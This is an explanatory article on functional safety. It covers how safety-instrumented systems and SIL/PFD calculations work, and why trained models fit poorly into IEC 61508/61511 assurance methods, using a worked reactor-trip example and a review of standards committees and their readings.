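# Why there is no agreed framework for AI reliability in safety-instrumented systems

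## How a safety-instrumented system works and how its reliability is judged

A safety-instrumented system (SIS) automatically brings an industrial plant to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises. It closes a valve, stops a pump or cuts the power when pressure, temperature or level exceeds what the equipment can withstand. Refineries, chemical works, gas platforms and paper mills all have them, and railways and machine builders use similar systems, such as automatic train stops and guard interlocks. Engineers have an accepted method for stating how reliable an SIS must be and for showing that it is. No comparable method is generally accepted for components that use machine learning, where a program is fitted to data instead of having its rules written out. This is because particular steps in the conventional method do not suit trained components.

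### From sensor to valve

A safety-instrumented system (SIS) has sensors that measure the state of the plant, a logic solver that determines from the measurements whether action is needed, and final elements, usually valves, that carry it out. In the pressure vessel example in *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024), pressure transmitters feed a programmable safety controller, which uses an if-then rule to operate a shutdown valve. Each such protective task is a safety-instrumented function (SIF), and one SIS usually performs several. A demand is an occasion when the plant needs a function to act. Demands may be years apart, and between them the function does nothing visible.

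The plant also has an ordinary control system, which runs the process from minute to minute and has its own sensors and valves. According to *Functional safety*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), engineers normally design control systems for flexible operation and maximum production, not to prevent accidents, and accidents often result from control system failures. Engineers therefore keep the SIS separate from the control system. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a storage tank that begins to overfill because its control valve opens when it should not. The SIS on that tank has its own level transmitter, logic solver and shutdown valve. If it shared the control system's transmitter, one faulty reading could cause the overfilling and also prevent the SIS from detecting it.

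A safety function can fail by not acting on a demand, or by acting when no dangerous condition exists. An unnecessary shutdown, called a spurious trip, interrupts production, and operators who see too many lose patience with the function. The same device can fail either way. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, lists the failure modes of a pressure transmitter as no measurement, a signal outside its normal electrical range, a reading that is too low, and one that is too high. For a function that guards against overpressure, the low reading is dangerous and the high reading causes a spurious trip. A shutdown valve may fail to close, close late, close without cause, or leak once shut.

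### The two standards and the safety lifecycle

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective and control systems working correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main functional safety standards for the process industries, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. IEC 61508 applies to safety-related systems built on electrical, electronic or programmable technology in any sector, and one of its seven parts covers software. Sector standards derived from it include IEC 61511 for the process industries, IEC 62061 for machinery and IEC 61513 for nuclear power plants.

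Under IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the current text of IEC 61511-1, manufacturers of devices follow IEC 61508, while those who design, integrate and use safety-instrumented systems follow IEC 61511. The division also depends on programming language, which matters for AI. IEC 61511 covers the programming of safety controllers in restricted languages, such as ladder diagrams, in which an engineer combines ready-made functions from a library. Anyone who writes safety software in a general-purpose language such as C++ must follow the software part of IEC 61508. Engineers don't build neural networks as ladder diagrams, so a trained model in a process plant would probably fall under IEC 61508 even where IEC 61511 governs everything around it. Myklebust and colleagues treat the division of AI between the two standards as unsettled.

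The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition of its first part closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The current edition of IEC 61511 is the second, published in 2016 and amended in 2017. The package of parts that IEC (2026) put on sale in February still contains that version.

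Both standards organise the work as a safety lifecycle. It begins with a hazard and risk assessment, which establishes how much the plant must reduce each risk. Engineers then divide that reduction among the available protections, which may include relief valves and alarms as well as the SIS. They write a safety requirements specification for the SIS, design and build the system to meet it, install it, and validate it by demonstrating that the finished installation meets every requirement. The operator then maintains the system, tests it periodically, controls every modification and finally decommissions it. HSE singles out one management process, the functional safety assessment, in which assessors judge the safety the system has achieved.

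### Safety integrity levels

The risk assessment gives each safety-instrumented function a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades of required risk reduction. For a function that faces a demand no more than about once a year, the grade is defined by the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that the function does not act when a demand occurs. The bands in the table come from Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems*, and the last column adds the equivalent factor by which the function cuts the frequency of accidents.

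| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Each level is ten times stricter than the one below. Functions that face more frequent demands, or act continuously, are rated on a parallel scale based on dangerous failures per hour. Most shutdown functions in process plants belong in the low-demand table, because a plant with a good control system should not need an emergency shutdown every few weeks.

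### A worked example: the reactor trip

If cooling fails in a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat, the mixture warms up and the reaction speeds up, which releases heat even faster. This runaway reaction raises the pressure and can burst the vessel, so the reactor has an overpressure trip. A transmitter measures the pressure, a logic solver compares it with a fixed limit, and a valve shuts off the feed if the pressure exceeds that limit.

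Dangerous undetected failures account for most of the PFD of such a trip. A valve that is stuck open, for example, looks like a working valve until it has to close. Operators find these faults with proof tests, in which they periodically exercise the function and repair whatever does not work. Calculating the PFD requires two quantities, the rate λ of dangerous undetected failures and the interval τ between proof tests.

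If failures arrive at a constant rate, the chance that the function has already failed at a time t after the last test is 1 − e^(−λt), which for small values is very nearly λt. It starts at zero after each test and climbs in a straight line to λτ just before the next. The average over the interval is half the final value:

PFD ≈ λτ / 2

Suppose the transmitter, logic solver and valve of the reactor trip have a combined dangerous undetected failure rate of 5×10⁻⁷ per hour, and the operator tests the trip once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Then the PFD is 5×10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2, or about 2.2×10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 range. If, once every ten years, cooling fails badly enough to cause a demand on the trip, the vessel would suffer a dangerous overpressure about once every 4,600 years with the trip, compared with once every ten years without it.

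Lundteigen and Rausand point out that the PFD can also be read as the fraction of time the function is unavailable. For the reactor trip, that is about 19 hours a year in which the plant runs without protection and nobody knows it. According to the formula, the operator can halve the PFD by testing twice a year, while stretching the interval to five years raises it to about 1.1×10⁻² and drops the function into SIL 1 with no change to the equipment.

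The derivation assumes that the failure rate stays constant, the proof test finds every hidden fault, the repair leaves the function as good as new, and repair time is short enough to ignore. Reliability engineers state these assumptions openly. None is exactly true of a real valve, but they are close enough to be useful, and engineers can correct the failure rate from experience. A single trip with this rate would fail dangerously about once in 228 years, which is too rarely to learn from. At a site with 25 of them, yearly tests would be expected to turn up a failure about every nine years, and across an industry with thousands, there will be many every year. The failure rate used in the calculation comes from populations of similar devices that wear out in similar ways.

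### Random and systematic failure

That calculation covers only random hardware failures, which come from physical wear or chance, as when springs weaken, seals stick or electronic parts age. No one can predict when a given transmitter will fail, but the failure rate across a large number of them is predictable.

Unlike random hardware failures, systematic failures come from errors in the specification, design or software, and they recur whenever the same conditions do. If an engineer entered the wrong pressure limit, the reactor trip will act too late every time, even if the logic solver is replaced with a new one running the same program. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), a reprint of the 2003 first edition of IEC 61511-1, states in its notes that engineers can quantify the rate of random hardware failures but have no statistics for systematic ones, because the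 events that cause them are hard to foresee. It adds that the part of safety integrity relating to systematic failures usually cannot be quantified.

So software gets no failure rate in the reactor calculation, and the 5×10⁻⁷ covers only the electronics of the logic solver. Assessors trust the program because of how it was developed. Its developers specified what it had to do, designed it to that specification, coded it in a disciplined way, and checked the product of each stage against the requirements for that stage. Higher safety integrity levels require more demanding methods. A claim of SIL 2 for the reactor trip therefore rests partly on a calculation for the hardware and partly on judgement about the quality of the engineering.

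IEC 61508 also limits the SIL a subsystem can support according to the structure of its hardware. In the table that Rausand reproduces for complex subsystems, a subsystem with no redundancy, in which between 60% and 90% of failures are harmless or caught by self-diagnosis, can support no more than SIL 1, however low its PFD. Engineers can raise this limit by adding channels, for example by using three transmitters of which any two can trigger the trip. But extra channels do little against faults they share. In a two-out-of-three example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a tenth of the failures affect all channels at once, and those shared failures account for nearly nine tenths of the PFD. Identical copies of a program are the extreme case because they share every error in it.

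Hardware is judged by a number and software by a process for historical reasons. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian printing of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, describes how the discipline concentrated on random failures when safety functions consisted of hardware alone. As software took over, attention shifted to systematic failures, and engineers learned a great deal about how to avoid them in conventional programs. Machine learning departs from the method behind that knowledge because data replace much of the specification.

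### How a trained model comes into being

A trained model is a program with a general structure and many adjustable values, called parameters. To make one for the reactor, engineers would collect records of temperature, pressure, feed and cooling, from past operation or from simulation, and mark which of them ended in a runaway. They would then divide the records into training, validation and test sets. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match the marks in the training set. The engineers use the validation set to compare different versions of the model, and the test set, which played no part in the training, to estimate how often the finished model is wrong on new cases. They then install the model at the plant, where it computes an output from live readings. After that they have to watch for drift, a change in the plant or its data that makes the model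 less accurate, and retrain and retest the model if necessary. Myklebust and colleagues name several difficulties with this procedure, including that it implements the specification only indirectly, that the data may be incomplete, and that nobody can readily explain the trained model's outputs.

Incomplete data are a particular problem for safety functions because the events that matter are rare. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that repeatedly reinforcing a model with common cases can steer it away from behaviour that is infrequent but real. A well-run reactor, for example, may produce years of records of normal operation and none of a runaway.

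### Three places where AI can enter

The scope of ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers three different uses of AI, and the reactor can illustrate each of them.

- **AI inside the safety function.** A trained model takes part in the decision to shut off the feed. If it misses a runaway, the function has failed.
- **AI in control of equipment that a conventional function protects.** A trained model adjusts feed and cooling to get more product out of the reactor, while the fixed pressure trip stands guard. The trip's PFD does not change, but the number of demands may. If the AI controller pushed the reactor into trouble once a year instead of once in ten years, accidents would become ten times as frequent with the same trip in place.
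- **AI as a tool for designing safety functions.** An engineer uses it to draft the requirements specification or to check a hazard analysis for conflicting assumptions, and the system that ends up in the plant may contain no AI at all. The danger is that an error gets past the people who review the draft.

The technical report also grades AI technologies by how far existing standards can deal with them, and their uses by how directly they affect safety. In process plants, using AI as a design tool is closest to everyday practice. Myklebust and colleagues suggest AI assistants for repetitive work such as classifying failures from maintenance records, and they expect AI inside a safety-instrumented function only in rare cases. However, the conventional account of reliability is hardest to apply in those rare cases.

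### The reactor trip with a trained model in it

Suppose a developer replaces the fixed pressure limit with a trained model. Every second, the model reads temperature, pressure, feed rate and coolant flow and estimates the chance that the reaction will run away within ten minutes. If the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold, the logic solver shuts off the feed. A developer could reasonably want this because the model might detect a runaway from the pattern of several readings before the pressure has risen far, and it might not trip on a harmless pressure spike that would have tripped the old function.

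The hardware calculation still applies. The transmitters, the computer and the valve still age, a yearly proof test still finds most of their hidden faults, and λτ/2 still gives their share of the PFD, which is somewhat larger than before because there are more sensors. But the function can now fail even when every component works, because the model can return a low probability in the early stages of a runaway. Nothing has worn out in that case, so there is no λ, and a proof test finds the problem only if the tester happens to feed in a pattern that the model gets wrong. The old rule could also be wrong if somebody had chosen the wrong limit, but it only compared two numbers, so an engineer could check it completely in an afternoon.

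One candidate for the missing figure is the share of real runaways that the model fails to recognise. Adding this share to the hardware's 2.2×10⁻³ gives the PFD of the whole function, which is about 0.012 if the model misses one runaway in a hundred. That would lower the function from SIL 2 to SIL 1, however good the valve is. For the function to stay within SIL 2, the model would have to miss fewer than about 8 runaways in 1,000.

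The arithmetic is easy, but p is hard to estimate. Failure rates for valves come from thousands of valves in service. A reactor with one demand every ten years supplies only ten cases in a century, so p would have to be estimated from a great many simulated or historical runaways. The estimate would hold only to the extent that those runaways resembled the ones this reactor is going to have. p could also change without anyone modifying the program, because a new catalyst or a fouled cooling jacket alters the patterns that come before a runaway.

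The alternative is to treat the model as software and ask for evidence about its development instead of a reliability figure. The code libraries that run a neural network would pass, because reviewers can examine them by the usual methods. But the parameters determine the behaviour that matters, and nobody wrote them to a specification. A reviewer cannot check several thousand fitted values against an aim such as "predict runaways" the way one checks a line of code against a requirement. Myklebust and colleagues list the additional lifecycle stages such a function would need, including analysis of the risks that the AI itself brings, data preparation, training, and monitoring of inputs and outputs in service. They note that existing functional safety standards do not cover these stages.

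IEC 61511 also allows a component to be accepted on the basis of a documented record of previous use. This works well for a transmitter that has served for years in similar plants. A model trained on one reactor's data has no such record at the next reactor, and retraining it, the normal remedy for drift, produces new parameters with no service history.

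## Why no agreed framework has formed

According to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, a 2024 guide from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, engineers had no generally agreed body of knowledge about what would be enough to assure the safety of AI. Some of the reasons lie in how standards bodies work, and committees have recently removed several of those obstacles. The obstacles that come from the technology itself have been harder to remove.

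### Five problems of verification

Verification means checking that a system meets its requirements. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards printing) lists five reasons why verification is difficult for a trained model, and all five affect the reactor trip.

The trained model has no prior specification. For the old trip, an engineer wrote down a pressure limit and a response time, and a tester could check both. The trained model's engineers write down only the goal of shutting off the feed before a runaway. Training then determines which patterns of readings count as dangerous, based on the marked records and the formula that scores the model's errors. If an assessor finds that the model ignores a slow loss of coolant, they can point to the general goal but not to a requirement that a developer implemented wrongly.

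Engineers also cannot separate the model's behaviour into parts. In a conventional system, they assign each hazard its own countermeasure, such as one rule for high pressure and another for lost coolant flow. They design these rules not to interfere with each other and check each one alone. Suppose the trained model misses runaways caused by contaminated feed, so the developers add 500 simulated examples and retrain it. Retraining can alter every parameter, so the new model may catch the contaminated feed but miss a pump failure that the old one recognised. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020), a study aimed mainly at cars, concluded that developers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining.

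Test coverage of a trained model is limited because the model's structure does not match the structure of the problem, as that of ordinary software largely does. In a conventional pressure trip, the pressure limit appears in both the requirement and the code, so a few tests just above and below it reveal most of what a tester needs to know. Nothing in a neural network's parameters corresponds in this way to a condition such as "loss of cooling".

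How much this matters depends on the number of possible inputs. If the reactor model used only the current values of its four readings, each rounded to one of 100 levels, it would have 100 million possible inputs. A computer running 10,000 cases a second could try them all in under three hours. If the model instead used a minute of readings, or 240 numbers, it would have 10⁴⁸⁰ possible inputs. Each test also needs a known right answer, and according to the technical report, developers cannot prepare enough of these to cover all outcomes within a normal development schedule.

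The fourth problem is unpredictability, which has caused some confusion. *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026), a set of slides by the committee's secretary, describes AI systems as probabilistic, with outputs that can change even when the inputs stay the same. Many chatbots behave this way because they pick their words partly at random, but the reactor model is a fixed calculation that returns the same estimate whenever it receives the same readings. It is still unpredictable in that an engineer cannot tell what the estimate will be without running the model, or infer it from a similar case. Very small changes to an input can sometimes alter a network's output drastically. Attackers usually have to construct such changes, but the technical report mentions sensor noise and hardware faults as possible natural causes.

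The fifth problem is drift, which takes two forms. In data drift, the readings change, as when cooling water warms in summer or a technician fits a new transmitter with a slightly different offset. In concept drift, the same readings come to mean something different, as when a more active catalyst makes a previously harmless temperature dangerous. Drift affects the old trip much less, because its limit is based on the strength of the vessel, which bursts at about the same pressure whatever the catalyst. Retraining the model for the new conditions can disturb behavior that was correct before.

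### Neither hardware nor ordinary software

Engineers assess hardware by its failure rate and software by its development process, but neither method suits a trained model. The model's errors are systematic, because the same readings produce the same miss every time. Developers still routinely describe models by error rates, which is possible because the readings that cause a miss arise at random in the plant. Suppose a model misses every runaway reaction that starts with water leaking into the vessel and recognises all others. At a plant where one runaway in a hundred starts that way, it misses 1% of them. At a plant with older pipework, where one in ten does, the same model misses 10%, and the trip no longer qualifies even for SIL 1. The error rate therefore depends on both the model and the plant, whereas a valve's failure rate depends mostly on the valve.

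Specialists disagree about whether a random failure rate for AI is worth having. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that measuring software through random failures is technically infeasible and unhelpful, because it does not uncover the design faults that cause systematic failures. She extends the objection to machine learning. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the safety consultancy Adelard accepts that a pre-trained model's failures are systematic in principle. But Adelard finds it more practical to treat them as random, because nobody can work out in advance which inputs will cause them.

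If Khlaaf is right, the reactor's PFD calculation has no value to use for the model. Adelard's approach provides one, but it is only as reliable as what is known about how the plant's runaways begin. The usual techniques for random failures still work poorly under this approach, because they trace a system failure back to a failed component, and a neural network has no component that corresponds to a missed leak.

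Treating the model as software raises a different kind of problem. An annex to ISO/IEC TR 5469 assesses how far each software technique in IEC 61508 applies to AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards text distinguishes elements that are the same in every application, such as code libraries, from those specific to one use, mainly the model. The table gives the assessments that matter most for the reactor.

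| Technique in IEC 61508 | Code libraries | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding standards and restricted languages | Applicable | Very difficult to apply |
| Tracing requirements into the software | Applicable | Difficult where nobody can fully define the requirement |
| Structural coverage, or running every statement and branch in tests | Applicable | Possible for the code that describes the model, but less informative |
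| Formal proof | Possible for portions | Hardly possible for the whole application |
| Black-box testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs | Applicable | Applicable |

Structural coverage is the clearest example of a technique that can still be applied to a neural network but no longer serves its purpose. In a conventional program, different situations cause different branches of code to run, so a branch that no test has reached may hide a fault. A typical neural network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input. A single test can therefore run every line of code, which gives the tester full coverage but almost no information about which runaways the model would miss.

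The annex accepts most of the other techniques, including failure analysis and configuration management, and gives an example in which traceability works. Standards for devices that detect people near machinery can require a certain number of pixels or measurement samples to return a value within a stated tolerance, and a developer can trace that requirement whatever technology meets it. The reactor's engineers could similarly require the model to respond within 30 seconds to any loss of more than a fifth of the coolant flow. But a fixed rule could also meet that requirement, and the developer wanted a trained model for the patterns that nobody knew how to write down.

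Even complete compliance would not bring the usual assurance. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that a learned component can give wrong outputs even when its developers have carried out every stage of design and implementation properly. In conventional software, a wrong output means somebody made a mistake, and better discipline makes mistakes rarer. But a trained model generalises from a finite set of examples, so some error is normal even when it generalises well.

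### The nuclear regulator's study

In a study finished in March 2026, Adelard observes that conventional assurance assumes a complete specification that gives the right behaviour for every input. If engineers had one for a task now given to AI, they could probably program the task without AI. The lack of a specification is therefore closely tied to the reason for using machine learning, and more careful paperwork would not fix it.

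The reactor is an easier case than many of those the consultants had in mind. A reactor either runs away or does not, so simulated runaways have objectively right answers, whereas deciding whether a picture shows a cat is partly a matter of judgement. Checking the model is harder in service, because once the trip has shut off the feed, the runaway does not happen, and the operators may never learn whether the model prevented an accident or stopped production unnecessarily.

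The study explains that a good result on held-back data proves less than it seems to, because the training and test sets usually come from one collection of records. If that collection contains no runaways that begin with a leak, the model can score perfectly and still fail to detect them. Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundary values because they can rely on a program to behave predictably in between, but AI models have shown defects far from any expected boundary. Adelard also found little evidence that a model's stated confidence corresponds to its probability of being right, and advises against relying on it in operation. This is a problem for the reactor model, whose only output is an estimated probability.

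Real records contain few faults, so developers may turn to simulation, which can generate as many as they need. However, every simulator simplifies, and nobody can say how much a small simplification changes the resulting model. Adelard therefore expects it to be hard to build confidence in a model trained only on simulated data.

An owner who tried to counter drift with a system that keeps learning in service would have to demonstrate that every change the system could make to its own behaviour is safe. The consultants consider this infeasible in most cases and assume throughout that training stops before installation. Even then, almost any change to the training process means validating the resulting model from scratch, because merely reordering the training records can produce a significantly different one.

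British nuclear practice justifies a computer-based safety system in two ways, both of which are weaker for AI. Developers show that they followed good practice from specification to commissioning, and independent assessors examine the finished product. Good practice for AI is unsettled, and following it does not remove faults stage by stage as it does in ordinary software. Assessors can analyse the code for run-time errors, but they often have little beyond black-box testing for the trained model.

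Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, and gives the probability of failure on demand as an example of a reliability measure. It does not rule out AI where the rest of the system can tolerate the component's failures. It also makes an exception for "the simplest applications", and this exception deserves more attention than the study gives it. A reactor model might well qualify if it used only four rounded readings and engineers could test it on every possible input, but a model that used an hour of readings from forty instruments would not.

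Practitioners disagree about such cases too. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Kindermann (2025) expects that he would have to defend any use of AI in a safety function today. Kindermann, who is head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, adds that he may one day have to defend leaving it out. He reports that some people believe that day has already come for applications with fewer inputs than a self-driving car.

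### How far the committees are to blame

A common explanation for the missing framework is that AI specialists and functional safety engineers have worked separately, and there is good evidence that they have. Khlaaf describes AI researchers who borrowed hazard analysis methods without the conditions those methods depend on. She also found that many of them used "safety" to mean that a system does what its designers intend, while safety engineers ask what harm a system could do even when it works as intended. The word "validation" causes similar confusion, because in machine learning it refers to a check during training and in functional safety to a demonstration on the finished system.

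The split between the two communities is a weaker explanation for the present situation. By 2022 they were already writing ISO/IEC TR 5469 together, according to *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. BSI, the British standards body, describes the follow-up document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as the work of a joint group from both committees. Belliardi's slides list 64 members in that group. Its two convenors, Audrey Canning and Riccardo Mariani, also lead or co-lead the groups that maintain the main parts of IEC 61508. The group that maintains IEC 61511, the process industry standard, has 94 members and a different convenor, so the connection to process plants is less direct.

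A shortage of experts' time may now be a bigger obstacle than separation. Ladkin (2024), who convenes an IEC project on software for safety systems, said he was limiting his involvement because he felt overexposed to standards committees and because the German standards body charges fees for taking part in its work. This is one person's account, but anyone joining through the same body would face the same fees.

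Separate rules for each industry may be another reason. The IET lists different functional safety standards for cars, railways, aircraft, machinery and process plants, and the car industry has also produced its own AI specification, ISO/PAS 8800. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the specification's technical content would be useful in other industries. If so, the division between industries wastes effort but does not prevent a solution in one from spreading to the others.

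The guidance available from the car industry is incomplete, however. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for the AI component. No one has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. In process plants, the SIL of the reactor trip already sets a limit on missed runaways, but it is difficult to show that a model meets it.

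Disagreement over what counts as AI has taken up time. Kindermann remarked that it was odd to standardise safety and AI "while there still is debate about what AI really is". The KAN article describes a related dispute about the technology classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469. The report classifies a technology by whether existing standards can deal with it, and the report was written because those standards did not deal with AI. Critics wanted the classes to depend on the features of the technology itself.

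But the committees have proceeded without settling the definition. The draft third edition of IEC 61508-1, as BSI presents it, refers to "software technology classes" and mentions artificial intelligence only in a note. The label would make little difference at the reactor anyway. Adelard counts even linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, as a simple form of AI based on learning. An engineer could check such a model's few coefficients in an afternoon, as with the old pressure limit. A network with several thousand parameters would be much harder to check, whether or not it is called AI.

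Standards procedures are slow, but faster voting would not have filled the gap in known methods. An international standard passes through a committee draft and then two formal votes, each requiring approval from at least 75% of the national bodies voting (ISO, 2025). Delay does more harm for AI than for valves, because a description of good practice in AI can be out of date soon after publication. The KAN article expected ISO/IEC TR 5469 in mid-2022, but it came out in January 2024. Even then, the report stated that no suitable methods were known for the technologies in its most difficult class.

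The lack of public failure data is the organisational cause most closely tied to the technical problems. Companies install few trained models in safety functions because no one can show how reliable they are, which is partly because so few are in service. Sharing failure records would help, but less than it did for hardware, because an average failure rate across models trained at different plants might not be accurate for any of them. Pooling records would work better if a manufacturer sold one unchanged model with many identical reactors. Investigators also need to reconstruct what went wrong, and Belliardi warns that incidents involving machine learning may not be reproducible. For a fixed model like the reactor's, the operator can avoid this by storing the readings and the exact version of the model.

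### What better models could change

Some of these difficulties would shrink as models improve. A more accurate model misses fewer runaways, and one whose output varies smoothly with its inputs lets testers infer more from each case. Models that people can read would restore some of the review that neural networks prevent. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026), a case study on ethylene oxidation, used a method that learns logical rules from data. The rules classified process failures better than both a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. An assessor could question such a rule as they would a pressure limit, and could ask a chemist whether it makes sense. The intended use was to assist operators, which is less demanding than triggering an automatic trip. Readability also has limits, since the Bureau of Indian Standards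 text notes that even decision trees soon become too complicated to understand in real applications.

Better models would help less with the missing specification. If engineers do not know every way their reactor can run away, a better model may recognise more of them, but the engineers still have no complete list to check it against. A better model might also detect changes in the plant earlier, but someone would still have to decide whether the old evidence applied to the new conditions. Rapid progress also creates a problem, because each replacement model starts with no service record.

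A large gain in reliability could also go unnoticed at the plant. Suppose one model misses one runaway in 100 and its successor misses one in 100,000. At a reactor with one demand every ten years, even the first model has about a 74% chance of catching every runaway for 300 years.

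## Keep AI out of the safety function

The simplest response to these difficulties is to build safety functions without trained models and use AI elsewhere in the plant. In *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026), for example, Michael Bearman credits AI with improving warehouse operations but opposes giving it responsibility for safety.

### The case for a simple trip

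The reactor trip performs one function, which it may have to do once in ten years. Supporters of exclusion conclude that engineers should be able to understand it completely before they install it. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker, summarizes this view as "Functional safety loves simplicity". It cites the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who held that a designer can make software so simple that it clearly has no faults, or so complicated that any faults are hard to see. A pressure limit is an example of the first and a neural network of the second.

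Assessors already apply this preference. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) tells them to check that developers have kept the safety-related part of the software as small as practicable, because smaller software is less likely to contain errors and is easier to test. If safety and non-safety functions share software, all of it counts as safety-related unless the developer can demonstrate that the functions are independent. Suppose the reactor's owner wants the trip's logic solver to also run a model that forecasts catalyst life. The developer would have to demonstrate that the forecast can never take memory or processor time from the trip, or else develop the forecasting software to SIL 2. Running the forecast on another computer would be much easier.

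A protective function should also be predictable. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text, warns that unexpected behaviour from a safety system can confuse people and make a dangerous situation worse. When the fixed trip fires, operators know that the pressure has passed the limit, but if a trained model fires, they have to work out during an emergency what it reacted to. Lundteigen accepts that a trained model may cover more situations than its designers first considered, which could improve safety, but she adds that incomplete training data or declining performance could make it behave unexpectedly.

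The argument from independence is stronger when AI also runs the process. Suppose engineers train both the reactor's controller and its trip on the plant's records, which contain no case of contaminated feed. The controller may then mishandle contaminated feed and start a runaway that the trip does not recognise. Separate computers and sensors would not help, because both models have the same gap in their training data. A fixed pressure limit avoids this problem because it is based on the strength of the vessel.

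Supporters also argue that excluding AI from the safety function gives up little benefit. AI can still optimise production, forecast faults and help engineers with paperwork, and the fixed trip already prevents more than 99% of the accidents that would otherwise follow from demands on it.

### What Table A.2 says

Table A.2 of IEC 61508-3:2010, the software part of the general functional safety standard, is the text people most often cite as a ban on AI. It grades techniques for software architecture, the overall structure of a program, at each safety integrity level. One row is headed "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". In IEC (1997), a draft of the first edition, the rows around it include error-correcting codes, retrying a failed operation, and graceful degradation, which means dropping less important functions to keep the essential ones going. These are all ways for a program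 to cope with faults while it is running. In the reactor trip, AI for fault correction might detect that a transmitter was giving impossible readings and substitute an estimate of the pressure, which is a different task from deciding whether the reactor is about to run away.

The row has no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1, and lists it as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. These grades are in the 1997 draft and match later descriptions of the 2010 edition.

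"Not recommended" is weaker than a prohibition. Under the 1997 draft, a developer who wants to use such a technique must explain the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. Lundteigen similarly describes the current grading as strong advice against a measure, which developers should justify if they use it anyway. The assessor must be independent of the development work, which according to The 61508 Association means an independent person or department at SIL 2 and a separate organisation at SIL 4. The reactor's developers would therefore have to persuade an independent assessor, early in the project, that they had a good reason for using AI to correct faults.

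### Whether the row covers all AI

Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, read the standard broadly and say it "practically" forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. They cite the row in Table A.2 together with Table C.2, which lists properties that software should have, such as simplicity, predictable behaviour and freedom from design faults. Lundteigen goes further and states that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. She also cites Table C.2, whose properties she considers difficult to achieve with AI.

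In *AI at work*, a review of standards for a German research project, Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021) read the row more narrowly, as covering AI for error correction. They conclude that IEC 61508 does not address the specifics of AI systems at all. They also point out that Part 7 of the standard, which explains the techniques, describes AI as a very efficient way to predict, correct and control faults. Another part of the standard advises against the same technique.

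Morikawa and Matsubara take a position in between. They connect the AI row with dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running, and infer that the standards rule out learning in service. That would still allow a model whose training ends before installation. However, dynamic reconfiguration has its own row with the same grades in the 1997 draft, so it cannot be the whole reason for the advice against AI. Morikawa and Matsubara also believe that the standards exclude requirements that allow for a stated probability of error, which would affect a fixed model too.

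The row's age favours the narrow reading. It was already in the 1997 draft, and Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that "AI" has since come to mean systems based on machine learning. The committee could not have been judging today's neural networks, which people now use the row to exclude.

Readers have even drawn opposite conclusions from ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, which does not mention AI. Analog Devices reasoned from this that the advice in IEC 61508 would apply to cars, while Sovrano and Masetti concluded that ISO 26262 allows AI.

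The narrow reading fits the words of the row better, but it would not help the reactor's developers much. The 1997 draft requires the same kind of justification from anyone who leaves out a "highly recommended" technique. From SIL 2 upwards, these techniques include static analysis, which means examining a program without running it. Static analysis works on the code around a neural network but can show little about what the network has learned. The developers would still have to persuade the assessor, even if Table A.2 didn't mention AI. They would have more freedom at SIL 1, where the row is neutral and static analysis is only recommended.

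### The railway standard

The dispute over wording does not arise in EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, because its table of architecture techniques lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" without restricting it to fault correction. The table makes no recommendation for or against AI at Basic Integrity, the grade below SIL 1. In April 2026, the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment, *Railway Applications* (CENELEC, 2026), which explains the standard's position on AI without changing any requirement. The committee considered standards for AI in safety-critical systems too immature to justify less restrictive rules.

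The draft also corrects the misunderstanding that reads the row too broadly, as restricting the AI tools developers use. It states that the table covers software that runs in the railway system and does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code. An engineer could therefore use AI to draft test cases for a signalling program. The draft adds precautions, such as recording the version of any model a cloud-based tool uses and perhaps keeping a local copy, so that the engineer can reproduce the result years later.

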